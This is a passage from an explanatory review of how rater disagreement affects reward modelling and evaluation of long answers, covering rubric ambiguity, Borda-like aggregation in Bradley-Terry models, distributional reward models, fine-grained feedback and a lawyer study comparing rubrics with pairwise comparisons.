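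Nobody seems to have run the full test on long answers, in which two raters score the aspects of the same answers and also choose which answer is better. Hwang and colleagues came close, but only one expert scored the aspects of each report.

### Agreeing on the wrong interpretation

If gaps in the instructions cause disagreement, filling them should reduce it. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that adding representative examples and context to a rubric increased agreement between human raters and LLM judges. More complex rubrics tended to reduce agreement, so longer instructions aren't always clearer.

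Higher agreement also doesn't mean that raters have settled on the right interpretation. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five LLM judges from three companies. The researchers split each rubric into smaller criteria and found the ones the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, then rewrote those criteria to make them clearer, using the judges' verdicts and reasons but no human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria.

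On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the other criteria left it at about 0.57, so the gain came from targeting the disputed ones. But the judges did not agree any more with the human experts who had rated the same summaries. Their rank correlation with the experts changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

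Han and Kim explain that disagreement between judges can show where a rubric is ambiguous but not which interpretation the human raters had in mind. If "relevant" could mean either on topic or important, the model that rewrites the rubric has to pick one meaning. The judges will then agree with each other even if the experts used the other.

The confidence interval includes a small improvement, and the result may not apply to most long answers, which are harder to check than summaries of news articles. Three of the five judges were Claude models, and one of them had rewritten the criteria, so the new wording may have suited those three especially well. The method had no clear effect on either kind of agreement in two other datasets, HealthBench and a set of chat dialogues. In HealthBench, though, the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the test items, so even a large effect on those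 items would have been hard to detect.

Unclear wording can also turn a correct judgement into a wrong verdict. One HealthBench criterion counts as met only if the reply does not ask the user for more information. During Han and Kim's preparations, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply made up entirely of questions failed this criterion, but then marked the criterion as met. A human rater could easily make the same mistake with a criterion phrased in the negative, and clearer wording would fix it without favouring anyone's priorities.

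Other ambiguities can't be fixed so neutrally. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. For the answers about toll roads, someone would have to decide whether "complete" means explaining one road in depth or covering every use of the tolls. Either rule could bring the two economists into agreement about completeness, but each would favour a different answer.

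## Training on one combined label or on the spread of opinion

Some raters will choose different answers however clear the instructions are, and a developer has to turn their votes into training data for a reward model. The usual method gives each answer one score for all raters. The alternative is to train the model to also predict how much raters will disagree.

### How one score combines different priorities

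Suppose raters compare three answers to the same question: A is short, B is medium and C is long. Of these raters, 60% rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone reads carefully and sticks to their ranking. Each row shows how many raters prefer that answer to each of the others:

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
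| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to B, but a standard reward model gives B the highest score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that under certain conditions such a model ranks answers by the totals in the last column, which is equivalent to a voting rule called Borda count.

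*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores rank answers in the same order as their vote totals. The Bradley-Terry formula converts any set of scores into predicted shares of votes, and the scores fit best when each answer's predicted total equals its actual total. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so it must also have a higher actual total.

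The model's predictions match the totals but may not match the individual pairs. In this example, the best fit puts B about 0.3 points above A, and C about 1.2 points below A. The model predicts that 58% of raters will prefer B to A, but only 40% do. No set of scores could fit all three pairs, because A would need the same lead over B as over C. That would make B and C equal, but everyone prefers B to C.

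Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. A then wins both of its contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the model ranks A first. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is a different voting rule, called Copeland. So two routine ways of processing the same votes rank different answers first, even though no rater has made a mistake.

B has a reasonable claim to win, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and that critics say it favours bland ones. The votes don't show which answer is better for raters as a whole, because that depends on how much each group cares.

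Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If mentioning the grant makes an answer one point less useful to 80% of users and ten points more useful to the other 20%, the average benefit rises by 1.2 points, but the answer that mentions it loses 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

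Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and A would win.

### When the Borda result applies

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly.

The result also depends on which answers the developer includes. Nobody ranks C first, but removing it would give A a higher score than B, because 60% of raters prefer A to B. With C included, adding three near-copies of A would also put A ahead, with a total of 2.7 to B's 2.6, if raters were evenly split between the copies. Halpern and colleagues consider near-copies a particular risk with language models, which often write the same answer in slightly different words.

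Borda count and majority vote agree when a question has only two answers, as in many preference datasets. The model could then reproduce the three-answer problem only indirectly, by learning from many questions how people feel about short, medium and long answers. So the example shows that the problem is possible, but we can't tell from it how common the problem is.

A model that must score answers by their general features can also do worse than Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the model can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less.

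Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard model ranks answers by their average value if raters' scores vary around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently from one answer to the next. This condition holds when raters make random mistakes of similar size on every answer, which is also when majority voting works well. It usually fails when raters have different priorities, because they disagree more about some answers than others.

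Small errors in the scores can matter a great deal once a developer trains a language model on them. In an idealised version of this training, the new probability of writing an answer is proportional to:

original probability × exp(β × score)

Here β sets how strongly training pushes the language model towards high scores. If the model originally wrote A and B equally often, and B scores 0.3 higher, training would make it write B 1.35 times as often as A when β is 1, and 20 times as often when β is 10. The model can therefore end up writing B almost every time, even if B's lead is narrow because raters were divided.

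### Giving each answer a mean and a variance

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to train on the share of votes for each answer instead of the majority's choice. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for this approach in general, on the grounds that when annotators systematically disagree, their votes together are a much better guide to opinion than any single vote.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two Bradley-Terry models trained on MultiPref, one with shares of votes and the other with majority labels. Both were tested on a separate set of preferences using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The model trained on shares scored 0.236, while the one trained on majority labels scored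 0.295, worse than always predicting 50%.

But even then, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same lead whether raters waver or firmly disagree. Distributional reward models try to separate these cases. The version that Siththaranjan and colleagues call the mean-and-variance model works like this:

1. The model reads a question and an answer and produces two numbers, a mean (μ) and a variance (σ²). Together they describe a bell curve of the scores that different raters would give the answer.
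2. For two answers, the model works out how the difference between their scores varies. If the scores are independent, the difference also follows a bell curve, with a mean of μ_A − μ_B and a variance of σ_A² + σ_B².
3. The area of this curve above zero is the predicted share of raters who prefer A. In symbols, it is Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.
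4. Training adjusts the means and variances to make the actual votes as probable as possible.

Zhang and colleagues improved on this by using the strength of raters' preferences. In their model, a difference of less than 0.5 points is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 points is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant one. They trained the model to match the share of raters who gave each verdict. They also accounted for each rater's tendency to give similar scores to similar answers.

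Suppose two answers have the same mean. With independent scores, the model makes these predictions when the standard deviation of each answer's scores (the square root of the variance) is 0.3 or 1.4:

| Verdict | Standard deviation 0.3 | Standard deviation 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A significantly better | 0% | 22% |
| A slightly better | 12% | 18% |
| Tie | 76% | 20% |
| B slightly better | 12% | 18% |
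| B significantly better | 0% | 22% |

A single-score model would give the two answers in each pair equal scores. The mean-variance model predicts that most raters will be indifferent between the answers in the first pair and that many will have strong, opposite preferences in the second.

### Whether the models can find disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested several reward models on 500 new pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They measured how often each model gave a rater's chosen answer the higher score, and how well it identified pairs where raters had significant preferences for opposite answers.

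For the second test, Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in Movva and colleagues' study. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more likely to be disputed than a randomly chosen pair on which raters largely agree. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Single-score models don't predict disagreement directly, so the researchers treated a small gap between two answers' scores as a sign of it.

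| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance, original training method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, Zhang and colleagues' method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
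| Five-class model | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues trained single-score models that were slightly worse than guessing at finding disputed pairs, with AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.49. Two larger published models did no better on MultiPref, at 0.49 and 0.40. The new mean-variance model was better than guessing at finding disputed pairs, and it predicted raters' choices about as accurately as the standard models. The five-class model, which predicts the share of raters who will give an answer each score from 1 to 5, was the best at finding disputed pairs.

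Single-score models seem to fail because a small gap between two answers' scores is a better sign of a tie than of a dispute. One such model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, put the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when no rater opposed the majority's choice, 0.86 points apart when most raters called a tie, and 1.34 points apart when raters had significant preferences for opposite answers. Training a language model on such scores would push it almost as strongly towards one side of a dispute as towards an answer that everyone prefers.

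The improvement is real but small. If disputed pairs were as common in the test sets as in the full datasets, the test sets contained only about 55 and 75 of them, so each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.08 either way. An AUROC of 0.615 also isn't much use for sorting individual pairs. If 11% of pairs are disputed and a developer sets aside the 10% that the model rates most divisive, only about one in five of those would be disputed, assuming the model's ratings follow bell curves.

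A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't show raters split into two camps. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, propose a model that can. The model refines random noise in steps into a plausible score for the answer, and repeats this 32 times to build a distribution of any shape. As motivation, they cite HelpSteer2, where raters' helpfulness scores formed separate clusters for 28% of answers.

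That figure is weak evidence of separate camps, because each answer had only a few ratings. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, 40% of raters would give an answer the middle score, 20% would give each adjacent score, and 10% would give each extreme. This distribution has a single peak, but three raters drawn from it would leave an unused score between their ratings 40% of the time. The model's output is more informative. It had several peaks for 63% of the answers that received both low and high helpfulness scores, but also for 38% of those whose scores were at most one point apart. The model evidently detects something about disagreement, but it often predicts camps where the few available ratings show none.

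### Language models as judges of disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with LLM judges. When human raters had significant preferences for opposite answers in MultiPref, the judge still picked a winner 76% of the time, compared with 73% when raters agreed on the better answer and 43% when most called a tie.

The judge also tended to favour answering a request over refusing it or asking for clarification. In disputes over whether to refuse, it favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. When requests were ambiguous, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked the user what they meant.

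Zhang and colleagues then used their five-class model to search WildBench, a test in which LLM judges score answers to real users' requests. They examined the 50 requests that the model ranked as most divisive. In 21 of these, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge always preferred the answer that complied. In another six, a model being tested had asked the user for clarification, and its answer lost in five of them.

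Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such requests from tests of general ability. Removing them would make the tests fairer to models that follow a consistent policy, such as always asking when a request is unclear. But the tests would then lose the requests where a policy on disagreement matters most, so reporting results on them separately would be better.

### What comparisons can't reveal

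A mean-variance model gives each answer a variance as well as a mean, and the votes may not contain enough information to determine the variance. Fang and colleagues prove that the predicted votes stay the same if you add the same amount to every mean, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same number. For example, the model predicts the same votes for two answers with means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 as for two with means of 10 and 0 and standard deviations of 10. So comparisons can't show whether raters' scores differ by a little or a lot in absolute terms.

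Comparisons can still show which answers are more divisive. In the opening example, A gets 60% of the vote against both B and C, even though everyone prefers B to C. The model can fit these votes if scores for A vary much more than scores for B and C, but not if all three vary equally. Labels for strong and slight preferences also help, because Zhang and colleagues' fixed cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5 points set the scale.

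Fang and colleagues solve the problem with two additional yes-or-no labels for individual answers, which they call anchors. We can think of them as asking whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose "acceptable" means a score of 0 or more, "good" means a score of 1 or more, and raters judge two answers as follows:

| | Say it is acceptable | Say it is good | Mean | Standard deviation |
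| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer D | 90% | 40% | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Answer E | 65% | 45% | 0.75 | 1.96 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. On a standard bell curve, 90% of values lie above −1.28 and 40% lie above 0.25. For D, the one point between "acceptable" and "good" covers 1.53 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 1 / 1.53, or 0.65 points. The mean is 1.28 standard deviations above 0, or 0.83 points. D and E have similar means, but E's scores vary three times as much. Fang and colleagues prove that two such thresholds are always enough to find the mean and standard deviation if the scores follow bell curves.

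However, the anchor labels in their experiments came from existing reward models and LLM judges, not from people. A judge that gives each answer one score can't show how much human raters vary. The standard deviation may instead partly reflect how hard it is to predict the judge's score from the text.

The practical results are also mixed. With a small Llama model trained on MultiPref, one version with anchors was right on 80.4% of pairs in RewardBench, a common test of reward models, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on shares of votes. On the separate set of preferences mentioned earlier, the version with anchors was right on 58.2% of pairs and the Bradley-Terry model on 59.3%. The models without anchors had no access to the judge's labels, so some of the gain on RewardBench may come from learning to match those labels rather than from modelling disagreement.

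### One prediction for each rater

Another approach is to predict each rater's label. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a model with a shared network that reads the text and a separate final layer for each rater, trained only on that rater's labels. They tested it on 27,665 social media posts, each labelled as hate speech or not by about three of 18 raters.

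The model predicted labels for all 18 people and took a majority vote. This matched the human majority slightly better than a model trained on majority labels, with an F1 score of 59.5 compared with 57.3. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags. The spread of the 18 predictions also tracked actual disagreement better than standard measures of model uncertainty. Training took only about 9% longer.

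The method works less well for people who have labelled few examples. In a second dataset, 82 people labelled the emotions in Reddit posts, and the new model beat the ordinary one on only two of six emotions. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels each, it did better on four of the six, though the results still overlapped. Each emotion was rare, which made learning harder, so learning preferences between two answers may take fewer labels per person. But Xu and colleagues' experts judged only 20 pairs each, and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' experiments used short posts, not long answers.

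Newer methods share more information between raters. Xu and Jurgens describe models that represent each rater as a point in a common space, so that a rater with few labels can benefit from data on similar raters. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a version for reward models that learns a small set of scoring functions and how much weight to give each one for a particular rater. This is the weighted-sum model from earlier, except that the aspects are learned during training.

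All these methods require a record of who gave each verdict, which is also useful on its own. If we know only that 60% of verdicts favour A over B and 60% favour A over C, we can't tell whether the raters form two opposing camps or each waver between answers. If the same people make both comparisons, the camps in the opening example will produce 60% who choose A both times and 40% who never choose it. If everyone instead has a 60% chance of choosing A on each occasion, 36% will choose it twice, 48% once and 16% never.

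Halpern and colleagues report that with only one comparison per rater, developers can't tell whether raters are indifferent or split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild assumptions, two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the types of rater and how common each is. Most raters already judge many pairs, so developers could often get this information just by recording anonymous rater identifiers.

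### The spread mixes error with priorities

None of these models can identify from the votes alone why raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a verdict but isn't in the training data. Hidden context includes both differences between raters and random mistakes, and either can increase the predicted variance.

Their own experiment shows that the variance can reveal a mixture of criteria even when the model has no information about the mixture. In HH-RLHF, raters judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in predicted scores came from differences between answers' means rather than from the spread around each mean. The share was 89% for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness data,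 but 53% for one trained on both. Careless raters could have caused a similar drop, so the researchers could attribute this one to different criteria only because they knew how the data had been collected.

Wang and colleagues provide evidence that a predicted spread can also reflect uncertainty about facts. They had their model pick the best of several answers to mathematics problems, then discarded the 30% of problems on which its top two choices were hardest to separate. Accuracy was 57% on the remaining problems, compared with 51% on the full set. Because each problem has a right answer, this spread can't reflect differences in taste.

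Researchers sometimes interpret the spread of predicted scores as both uncertainty and disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the variance of its predicted scores as a measure of the model's confidence, and also says the shape of the distribution can capture disagreement among annotators. However, a developer should check the facts if raters are unsure which answer is correct, and consider offering both answers if raters want different things.

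Predictions for individual raters help more, because they can show that the same people consistently favour short answers. But they can't reveal lasting mistakes. Finding those would still require something like the second round in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study.

Measuring the spread also costs money. For the price of 10,000 verdicts, a developer can cover 10,000 pairs once or 2,500 pairs four times. Even four verdicts per pair give only a rough idea of opinion, since four raters from an evenly divided population will be unanimous one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues reasonably reply that a distributional model needs several labels only for its training data and can then predict disputes elsewhere, but with an AUROC of around 0.6, its predictions are a poor substitute for asking more people.

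### The system still has to give an answer

Describing disagreement more accurately makes the choice between answers explicit, but the developer still has to make it. A mean-variance model can reproduce the votes in the opening example almost exactly. In one version, A has a mean half a point above B's and a standard deviation of 2, while B and C have almost no spread and C's mean is just below B's. With these values, the model correctly predicts that 60% of raters prefer A to B. But a developer who chooses the answer with the highest mean will pick A, while one who subtracts 0.4 standard deviations from each mean, as Wang and colleagues do in one test, will pick B.

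Penalising spread makes sense when a divisive answer could do harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One distributional model ranked the harmful answer higher 32% of the time when using average scores, and 13% when penalising spread. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness stayed the same. When raters disagree only about length, however, the same penalty would favour answers that nobody strongly dislikes, even if most people would prefer a different one.

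A system could also vary its answers to match the raters' first choices, giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If users' preferences split the same way, users would get their favourite 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if the system always gave A. Users who prefer B would get their favourite 40% of the time instead of never, but users who prefer A would get theirs 60% of the time instead of always, and chance would decide which answer each user received.

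Defenders of modelling disagreement can reply that, instead of guessing, the system can ask whether the user wants a short or detailed answer, or learn this from earlier conversations. Everyone could then get the kind of answer they prefer, and the predicted spread of opinion would help the system decide when to ask. This is the best argument for keeping information about disagreement, because a model trained only on majority labels has no record of what the minority wanted.

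But asking delays the answer, and some users will have no settled preference. Developers who evaluate their systems with LLM judges may also discourage asking by accident, since Zhang and colleagues' judge gave lower scores to answers that asked for clarification.

Learning from past choices avoids the delay, but Movva and colleagues' small gain suggests this approach may need a lot of evidence about each user. Halpern and colleagues also report a concern that personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

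That risk is greatest when a user's choices come from error. A system can reasonably learn that someone wants shorter explanations of baldness. But if the person keeps choosing answers that say sunlight causes baldness because they don't know those answers are wrong, a system that adapts to their choices will keep giving them the same false explanation.

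## Replacing overall preferences with ratings of separate aspects

Separate ratings could help a system distinguish raters who prefer short explanations from raters who believe false ones. Raters would judge each aspect of an answer separately, and the developer would then choose openly how much each one counts. People who know the subject could check the facts, and readers could decide how much detail they want.

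In the weighted-sum model, the scores and the weights could then come from different people. If an expert had supplied the factuality scores for the novice in the earlier example, the novice's weights would have favoured the accurate answer. A developer can also average several raters' factuality scores to cancel out mistakes without averaging away anyone's preference for concision.

### Marking errors instead of picking a winner

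Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a language model this way. The questions were ambiguous factual ones, with reference answers of about 65 words. The model was tiny by current standards, but the method is easy to follow:

1. The model wrote an answer with relevant passages to draw on. Raters marked any part that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any part that was false or that the passages didn't support. They also noted information missing from the answer as a whole.
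2. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of mark. The relevance model gives every clause +1 if it finds no fault and −1 if it does. The factuality model does the same for every sentence, and the completeness model gives the whole answer one score.
3. They combined the three: reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factuality + 0.3 × completeness. A further term penalised the language model for drifting too far from its original wording.
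4. They trained the language model to write answers that earn a high reward.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a second version in the usual way, on the same raters' overall preferences between pairs of answers. On 200 new questions, raters found the first version's answers more complete than the second's 19.5% of the time and less complete 9.5% of the time. They also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant material in the first version's answers.

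The advantage in overall quality was less clear. Raters preferred the first version on 30.5% of the questions and the second on 24.5%, and called the rest ties. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in four.

### What changing one weight does

Wu and colleagues also trained versions with a higher and a lower weight for relevance, leaving the other two weights alone. The scores below come from the reward models:

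| Weight for relevance | Clauses without a relevance fault | Sentences without a factual fault | Completeness score | Length compared with the middle version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | −0.23 | 24% shorter |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | 0.14 | – |
| 0.2 | 43% | 86% | 0.24 | 11% longer |

A true but irrelevant sentence with two clauses earns 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight twice. Ignoring any effect on completeness, the sentence is worth +0.1 when the weight is 0.2, −0.1 at 0.3 and −0.3 at 0.4, so a small change in the weight decides whether the language model learns to include such sentences. The same reward models trained and scored the versions, so the table may make the versions look better than they are. But when Wu and colleagues read 30 examples, 24 followed the pattern.

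The disagreement between raters is now about this weight. Someone who wants a quick reply would choose 0.4, and someone who wants everything relevant and a little more would choose 0.2. Both could agree with every mark the raters made, and the marks don't favour either choice. The developer can now see the decision and can train a version for each group without collecting new ratings.

Weights can be misleading even when they are chosen openly. Factuality has the largest weight in the original formula, but the relevance model judges every clause, while the factuality model judges only whole sentences. So in a sentence with two clauses, relevance can change the reward by 1.2 points and factuality by only 1.0. Increasing the weight on relevance also made answers less factual, which few people would expect. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model then answered more directly and drew less on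 the passages.

### Training on rubrics

Since 2025, researchers have extended this approach from a few general kinds of error to written rubrics, often with criteria for a particular question. Typically, a language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the points it awards become the reward. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of the results. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) reported that training on checklists made models better at following instructions than training with a preference-based reward model. In medicine and science, Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics worked better than having a judge rate each answer on a single scale.

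These results suggest that rubrics are useful for training, but not that they capture what different readers want. Yang and colleagues point out that much of this work assumes a rubric derived from a reference answer is about as informative as one written by an expert. The evidence for that assumption comes from fields where reference answers are unusually clear-cut. But the reference answer to a question such as "What are toll roads for?" reflects a choice between depth and breadth.

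Other researchers derive the criteria from overall preferences. Rezaei and colleagues (2025) update a rubric during training by comparing pairs of answers, and others train a model to write rubrics from preference data. Both methods make the criteria visible, but the original disagreement remains in the data. If most raters preferred complete answers, a rubric learned from their choices will presumably reward completeness.

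### One rule for all reviewers

Conference organisers faced the same choice of weights before anyone trained language models on rubrics. Reviewers of scientific papers often score several criteria and then give an overall verdict, and some care more about novelty while others favour thorough experiments. In 2013, the organisers of a large AI conference tried to impose a common rule by telling reviewers to recommend strong acceptance for any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and did not score 1 on any.

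Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, note that under this rule a clearly written paper could qualify despite being below average in every other way. Many reviewers ignored the instructions. Noothigattu and his co-authors propose learning the rule from the reviews instead. They consider every rule under which a paper never gets a lower verdict for having higher criterion scores, and choose the one that minimises:

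total gap = sum over all reviews of |reviewer's verdict − rule's verdict|

They then apply the rule to each reviewer's criterion scores and use the result in place of that reviewer's own verdict.

Suppose five raters use this method on a long answer. They all give it 9 for completeness and 3 for concision, but their overall verdicts are 8, 8, 7, 3 and 2. If every rater judges every answer and they all agree on the criterion scores, the method gives the median verdict, which is 7. This replaces the verdicts of 3 and 2 from the two raters who care most about concision, and the result would be the same if both had said 1. The method still uses their scores for completeness and concision, but not the unusual weights they give those criteria.

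The formula is designed to resist extreme verdicts. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, within a broad family of formulas, only this one meets three conditions. First, when reviewers agree on a verdict, the formula must give the same one. Second, a paper whose verdicts are at least as good as another's must not end up below it. Third, reviewers must not be able to pull the result closer to their own view by misreporting it. If the formula used the average, the rater who gave a 2 could lower the result by giving a 1 instead.

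Noothigattu and colleagues applied their method to 9,197 reviews from a 2017 AI conference. Its top-ranked papers included 79.2% of the 649 that the conference had accepted, so it would have replaced about 135 of them. The researchers believe their selection is better because it represents the community's view, but there is no independent measure of quality to test this.

*No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) shows that the median can hide clear differences. A paper with verdicts of 8, 8, 3 and 8 gets the same median as one with 8, 8, 9 and 8. It also proves that if a method fixes this, respects unanimous verdicts and doesn't jump when verdicts change slightly, reviewers can gain by misreporting.

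The guarantees also assume that reviewers agree on the criterion scores, which is a more serious problem for long answers. Barceló and colleagues prove that without this assumption, a reviewer may be able to change the result a lot by misreporting very slightly. Raters of long answers often disagree about single aspects, so the guarantees may not hold when a developer would most need them.

Even when the method works, it amounts to a majority vote on how to weight the aspects instead of on which answer is better. This is an improvement, because a rater with unusual priorities can still point out a factual error that the others missed. But the minority's priorities are still lost. Barceló and colleagues mention that another conference used the approach in 2022 to identify reviews with "significant commensuration bias", a term for weighing criteria differently. If differences in priorities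 are legitimate, the organisers were treating an unusual opinion as a fault.

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning a separate rule for each group, such as theoretical and applied researchers, but leave open how to do this efficiently. Learning a rule for each person would need far more data, since most reviewers judged eight papers or fewer.

### Fitting weights to a million preferences

The common weights that Jahan and colleagues fitted also came from overall verdicts. Their dataset, LFQA-HP-1M, contains 1.3 million preferences on about 300,000 questions. It combines conversations from Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare chatbots), comparisons released by Xu and colleagues, and a much larger collection of posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange. A language model removed prompts that weren't questions or didn't need a long answer.

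For the Reddit and Stack Exchange posts, which make up well over 90% of the dataset, nobody was asked to compare two answers. The dataset counts one answer as preferred if it was posted later than the other but received a higher score. This partly allows for the extra time an early answer has to collect votes. But voters may not have read both answers, and the vote totals don't show whether they disagreed.

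The nine aspects are specificity, grammar, fluency, completeness, coherence, relevance, conciseness, use of examples and factuality. Jahan and colleagues fitted the weights to a balanced sample of the data. The full results show how close the weighted sum came to each LLM judge:

| Method | Preferences predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Weighted sum of nine aspects | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3% |
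| Llama 4 Scout | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o, given definitions of the nine aspects | 69.8% |

The test set had at most about 1,400 pairs, so gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The weighted sum also had an advantage over the judges because only it had learned from similar preferences. Language models supplied several of its aspect scores, including those for coherence and completeness, so the comparison doesn't show that a developer can do without language models. Stronger judges have also appeared since.

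Because the weighted sum gives each answer one total, it can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Gemini's choices formed such a circle in 15.3% of the cases tested, and GPT-4o's did in 4.7%. GPT-4o also tended to favour length, picking the longer answer in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with the human preference.

Rating separate aspects therefore loses little information about what most people prefer, at least compared with these judges. Hwang and colleagues found something similar with experts and much longer reports. Their LLM judge scored four aspects, and the equally weighted average of those scores matched an expert's verdict on 51.6% of pairs, almost as often as a second expert did (55.0%). The best single aspect matched it on 47.3%.

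But these results don't make overall preferences unnecessary. Jahan and colleagues needed them to find their weights, and Hwang and colleagues needed them to check whether equal weights were reasonable. Both methods also use one set of weights for everyone, so they can't explain why two people who see the same merits choose different answers.

### When lawyers compared and scored the same kinds of work

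Yang and colleagues tested more directly whether rubrics or comparisons better distinguish good work from bad. They used 30 tasks from a collection by Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks included analysing a court's order on a motion to dismiss and redrafting an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Each task came with an expert-written rubric of 2 to 26 criteria, which gave points for useful content and could deduct them for faults such as invented facts.

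The researchers needed a standard of quality that didn't depend on either method, so they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write each answer at an excellent, good or intermediate level. The level applied to six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. An experienced lawyer thought the differences between levels resembled those in junior lawyers' work. The model wrote 50 versions of each answer at each level.

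Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, took part. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons:

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Pairs of levels in the right order after combining lawyers' judgements | 91% | 57% |
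| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The second row shows the effect Condorcet described in his argument about juries. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels in each task. If each is right 66.9% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time, close to the actual 91%. Even when combined, the rubric scores were not much better than chance. Yang and colleagues note that if a rubric's average scores don't follow the intended order, adding more raters won't help.

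When two lawyers in the study judged the same pair of levels for the same task, they favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often lawyers disagree about the same two answers, because each lawyer saw one of the 50 versions, and two lawyers compared exactly the same pair of answers only three times. If each lawyer independently favours the higher level 66.9% of the time, two lawyers will match in 0.669² + 0.331² of cases, or 55.7%. The 55.3% therefore follows almost entirely from the first row of the table.

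### Why the rubrics did worse

Most criteria hardly distinguished the levels. On any single criterion, answers from different levels received the same points about three-quarters of the time. The excellent answer got more points than the good one in 13.3% of comparisons and fewer in 11.1%. In five rubrics the researchers examined closely, 80% of the criteria matched one of the six qualities, usually completeness, so a lawyer who noticed better judgement or more nuance may have had no criterion for recording it.

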